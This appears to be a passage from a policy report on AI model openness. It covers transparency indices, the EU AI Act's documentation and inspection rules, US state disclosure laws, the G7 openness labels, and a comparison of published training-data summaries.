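Readers used IQuestLab's complete test logs to discover that its coding model's score was too high, but none of these schemes would have given IQuestLab any points for publishing the logs. A developer that publishes only its scores gets the same credit on this point and avoids the embarrassment of readers finding such an error.

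The Transparency Index has indicators for whether outsiders could repeat a company's tests. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM provided the code and prompts needed to reproduce them. None of the companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests.

The index's access indicators mostly measure whether a company explains its policy. Five companies got the point for researcher credits, and Amazon and IBM got the point for specialised access. A company can earn the credits point by describing how it allocates them, even if each researcher gets too few for a serious audit. None of the indicators covers how many days outside evaluators had or whether they could see activations. Charnock and colleagues consider both essential to judging access.

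### One number or several

Artificial Analysis reasonably argues that a summary score covering data, methods and licences as well as weights improves on the existing habit of calling models "open" or "closed" based on weights alone. The company doesn't claim that a higher score is always better, since safety, competition or the law may justify withholding something. It also publishes the component scores alongside the total.

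Wan and colleagues argue that measuring transparency can increase it, and they have some evidence. After they sent companies their initial scores in 2025, discussions and corrections raised the average score by 9.7 points. Some of that increase came from clearing up misunderstandings, but companies also released new information. Eight of the 13 companies now disclose how they protect their weights from theft, while an earlier study of 16 companies found that 11 had published nothing about it.

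Scoring companies from the reports they submit works only while they care about their scores. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

A point also doesn't always mean the public has learned the fact in question. A company that trains on rented computers may not know how much energy it used, so Wan and colleagues now give it the point if it says so and names the supplier that has the figure. That is fair to the company, but someone who sees only the total would assume the energy use was public.

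Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept that people sometimes need a score, but warn that every simplification helps someone. They expect companies to lobby for scores that favor the easiest dimensions. In their survey, almost half of the text generators looked open when judged only on model weights, but just a handful did when judged on openness about instruction tuning. Kalra adds that researchers, lawyers, security specialists and musicians need different things, so no single way of weighting the dimensions will suit them all.

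An incomplete release blocks some kinds of scrutiny and allows others, which is a good reason to report the components separately. Hong and colleagues found children's identity documents in CommonPool without examining any model trained on it, and CAISI tested DeepSeek's models without seeing their training data. Kalra's further argument, that openness must be complete because selective transparency "blocks meaningful scrutiny", is therefore too strong.

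A total score is useful for putting pressure on companies, and for following one company over time if the indicators stay the same. It is a poor guide for choosing a model to study. A researcher planning a contamination study can ignore the total and look at two rows of the Artificial Analysis table, access to weights and access to data. OLMo 3 has full marks for both, but Nemotron Nano 9B v2 has full marks only for weights. A researcher who found no test questions in Nemotron's published data could not rule out that they were in the part Nvidia withheld.

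## What the law requires, artifact by artifact

The EU and several American states now have laws that can make AI developers publish more, whereas an openness index can only embarrass those that publish little. These laws mostly require descriptions, and none requires a company to publish its weights, training data, training code or evaluation logs. The European Commission has the broadest power to inspect the artifacts themselves.

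### What EU developers must write down

The EU's AI Act has special rules, mainly in *Article 53*, for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots. Providers must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. On request, they must also give technical documentation to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. This documentation must cover the "training and testing process" and the model's evaluation results. Companies that build the model into their own products get separate documents explaining what it can and can't do.

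The technical documentation is the closest thing to a training recipe that the law requires, and the authorities must keep it confidential. It includes test results, but Article 53 doesn't mention the logs that would let anyone check them.

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documents. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. The exemption makes sense for facts that people can establish from the weights, but it also removes the requirement to record how the model was trained, which outsiders can't work out from the weights.

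The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risks", the Act's term for the dangers of the most advanced models. Providers of exempt models must still publish a training-data summary and have a copyright policy. Some downloadable models may not qualify because of their licences. According to EOLE's *Open source in the AI age* (2026), a forum post for a European open source event, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026 under a licence with commercial restrictions. That licence may not be free enough for the exemption, whereas the MIT licence Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3 clearly is.

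### What the Commission can inspect

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

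*Article 92* of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if documents aren't enough to judge whether the provider has complied, or to investigate systemic risks. The article allows access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) specifies that the access requested can include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during use, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Apollo Research has been asking companies to give evaluators roughly this access voluntarily.

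The Commission can make a provider switch off logging that would track its tests, but only as far as needed to keep the evaluation confidential.

Independent experts can do this work on the Commission's behalf. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, but such contracts don't automatically disqualify them. This is probably necessary, because many of the people with the most experience of testing frontier models gained it by working with the providers.

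The regulation's list of possible types of access doesn't name training data or evaluation logs. The list is open-ended, and employee-level access could include both, but a provider might contest a request for something unlisted. The Commission doesn't have to evaluate any particular model, and Article 92 doesn't require it to publish what it finds.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a violation and sees a risk of serious damage. For an open-weight model, this power is far more useful before the weights are public.

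### Access for other evaluators and researchers

The EU's code of practice is the relevant text for most outside evaluators, who work for the developer under contract. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way. Signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access to models, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that this can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", none of which the code defines concretely. They try to define these with levels AL1 to AL3, and suggest the lowest for minor updates and the highest for models whose release depends on the result.

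"Best practice" is a weak standard if it means the best that companies currently do. If every company gave evaluators a week, that might count as best practice.

Researchers without a contract might use Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines. It applies to a chatbot only if the European Commission designates the chatbot, or its search function, as one of these. Even then, the article is meant for research into the risks a service creates for society, so it is better suited to requesting usage records than weights or training data.

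### American state laws

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve categories, including how they acquired and cleaned the data and whether it contains copyrighted material (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). OpenAI's disclosure lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Orr notes that it doesn't tell copyright holders whether OpenAI used their work. xAI sued over the law, arguing that it takes the company's trade secrets and compels it to speak. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

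Other state laws concern how companies manage severe risks. California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will impose a similar duty to publish frameworks and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

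A safety framework describes what a company plans to do. Outsiders can compare it with what the company later does, but they would need the model or the evaluation logs to check the test results behind a decision to release. Incident reports may not cover mistakes that cause no known harm. OpenAI's accidental grading of its models' reasoning, for example, probably wouldn't have counted as a critical safety incident.

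Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The value of these audits will depend on what auditors can inspect. Auditors can use internal records to check whether a company followed its own procedures, but they need access to the model to find out whether the company's tests missed something.

Mozilla mentions in passing that Washington "debated a ban and declined it" in 2026, apparently meaning a ban on open models. A ban on publishing weights would have deprived outsiders of the artifact they most often get.

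### The G7's four labels

Most of these laws don't define what people may call "open". On 29 May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) approved a shared vocabulary with four labels. All four require the developer to release the weights free of charge, along with the code needed to run the model.

| Label | Licence | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source AI with open data | Open source | Required | All of it |
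| Open source AI | Open source | Required | All of it, unless sharing is "legally or technically impossible" |
| Open weights AI | Open source | Not required | Not required |
| Weights available AI | Restricts use, for example commercially | Not required | Not required |

By these definitions, GLM-5.3 is open weights and Muse Spark Open is only weights available. The second label is stricter than the Open Source AI Definition, as the Open Source Initiative acknowledges, because it allows narrower exceptions to the requirement to publish training data. A developer that could share its data but prefers to keep it secret wouldn't qualify. A developer that can't share its data has to describe it in detail, including how it was collected, labelled and filtered.

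The labels still combine licences and artifacts in a single ranking. BloomZ would get the lowest label because of its licence restrictions, however much its developers disclosed. Evaluation logs and intermediate checkpoints don't affect the label.

The ministers also ask anyone who calls a model "open" to state which components are available and whether any restrictions apply, though neither this request nor the labels are binding. Such a statement is more useful than the labels because an auditor could see from it which BloomZ components are available and under what restrictions.

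### What the EU's summary form asks for

The EU's training-data summary requirement is the easiest of these mandates to test, because developers have published dozens of summaries. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what each must contain. Providers must give the amount of text, images, audio and video within very broad ranges, name large public datasets and their own web crawlers, and describe any data from users or other AI models. They don't have to disclose the exact mixture. They also don't have to say much about licensed data, because the rights holders already know about the deals.

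The Commission's instructions on reporting scraped websites are inconsistent. A footnote requires companies to list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content scraped. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or the top 1,000. But the main text calls for this information in "summarised narrative form". If a company had scraped 20 million domains, the top 10% would be two million names, which is too many for a narrative but could easily be published as a file.

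Companies have chosen to describe their training data in narrative form. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that no provider had named the specific sites it crawled. The lab also grades the summaries.

### Three summaries compared

The differences are clear in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the fully open Apertus 1.5. The grades in the last row come from the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*.

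| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, and unnamed datasets on sites such as GitHub | 18 named datasets, most with links |
| Websites crawled | Categories, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals" | Categories, plus domains "such as .com, .org, and .net" | No details, although the form states that crawlers were used |
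| Models that generated synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and unnamed others | Types of model only | No details |
| Grade for transparency | C+ | C | B+ |
| Grade for usefulness | D+ | D+ | A+ |

An auditor can check a lot using the Apertus summary. Two of the image datasets it lists are a subset of LAION's data and a recaptioned version of DataComp-1B. DataComp-1B comes from CommonPool, where Hong and colleagues found passports and credit cards. The auditor could download both datasets and check whether any known problems remain. The institute also links to the code it used to filter the text and gives an exhaustive list of its pretraining datasets. It claims that its training method prevents the model from memorising passages longer than 50 tokens. Because the weights are public, anyone can test that claim with the method Cooper and colleagues used on Llama.

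OpenAI and Anthropic don't name their image datasets, so nobody can make the same check on their models. Both name Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, but neither says which of its many dated versions it used. If they did, an auditor could search the right version for private records or test questions, but couldn't tell what survived the company's filters.

Summaries that name a company's crawlers help website owners a little. An owner who has told OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, to stay away can look for it in the site's server records. If it keeps appearing, the owner has evidence against OpenAI's statement that the crawler is designed to respect such instructions. The August review found that some companies, including Mistral, hadn't named their crawlers, so owners can't check those companies this way.

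Readers can also find details in the summary that need explaining. OpenAI says it crawled the web from approximately March 2013 to May 2026, and names only one crawler, GPTBot. But OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so someone else must have collected the earliest pages. They may have come from Common Crawl, but OpenAI doesn't identify the source in the summary. An outsider can ask OpenAI about this, and the AI Office can require an answer.

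### More summaries, with low grades

Developers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found four summaries, plus a Microsoft document in a similar format. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The lab had found 39 by 7 August, and its list now has 80. The threat of fines probably contributed to the increase, but companies also released more models in that time and the lab kept searching.

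The lab believes 46 other models should have a summary but don't. One is gpt-oss, whose training data outsiders have had to study from clues in its weights. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

Of the 64 summaries graded so far, 27 got a D+ or lower for usefulness. None from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta got more than a C. Blankvoort and colleagues base the grades on 242 questions about whether each part of a summary is complete, clear and easy to use. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 got the lowest marks. Asked whether it had used public data to train the model, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

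These grades measure how well a company filled in the form, not how much outsiders learn. In the original study, Bria AI got an A for usefulness with a summary that describes only licensed data, for which the form requires very little detail. The graders also couldn't check the answers against the training data, so a false summary could get a high grade if it was clear and complete.

### Whether better summaries would help

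Orr agrees that the summaries are vague but doubts that more detail alone would fix them, because knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why the company included it or how anyone could object. For example, companies don't explain how their crawlers choose which pages to collect, and research on crawlers suggests that these choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. Orr also argues that documentation written afterwards turns improvised decisions into a tidy story, so readers can't see what the alternatives were.

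This is a good argument about responsibility, because someone who wants a company to stop favouring English-language sites needs to know which decision caused the imbalance. It is less convincing about scrutiny. Hong and colleagues showed that CommonPool contained passports without needing to know why. Outsiders would also have to take a company's explanation of its reasons on trust. More detail about the contents would help them check a developer's claims more than an account of the reasons would.

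The Commission had reasons for asking for less. A precise account of the training mixture would help competitors copy a model. Listing every work in trillions of tokens would be a huge task, and developers often don't know who owns a given page. Publishing the data itself could expose the people it describes. The Commission also wrote the form mainly to help people enforce their rights, and an author or website owner may need only enough information to know whom to ask. The Commission lists research among the summary's purposes too, but a summary that satisfies a copyright holder may be of little use to someone looking for test questions in the training data.

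These reasons justify a summary, but not all of its vagueness. Naming the version of Common Crawl would take one line and tell competitors very little. A list of domains is more sensitive, because it could show rivals which sources are worth having. As a compromise, the Commission recommends that companies tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain, but this is voluntary. If it were compulsory and open to researchers, it would answer many of the questions that a published list would, without giving competitors the whole list.

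The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but the Commission has said it won't check work by work what went into a model. It could still use its inspection powers to compare a sample of a company's training data with the published summary. For closed models, no one outside the company and the Commission has a legal right to make that comparison.

### The rules by artifact and recipient

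| Artifact | The public | The Commission and experts it appoints | Evaluators the company chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No duty to publish | Access on demand during an evaluation | "Appropriate" access to the model under the EU code, which need not include the weights |
| Training data | A summary in the EU and in California | Not named in the access rules, though employee-level access could include it | No specific right to the data |
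| Code | No duty to publish | Source code on demand during an evaluation | No specific right |
| Training recipe | No duty to publish | Documentation of the training process on request, except for exempt open-source models | "Appropriate" information under the EU code |
| Evaluation logs | No duty to publish | Test results on request, with the same exemption; logs not named | No specific right |
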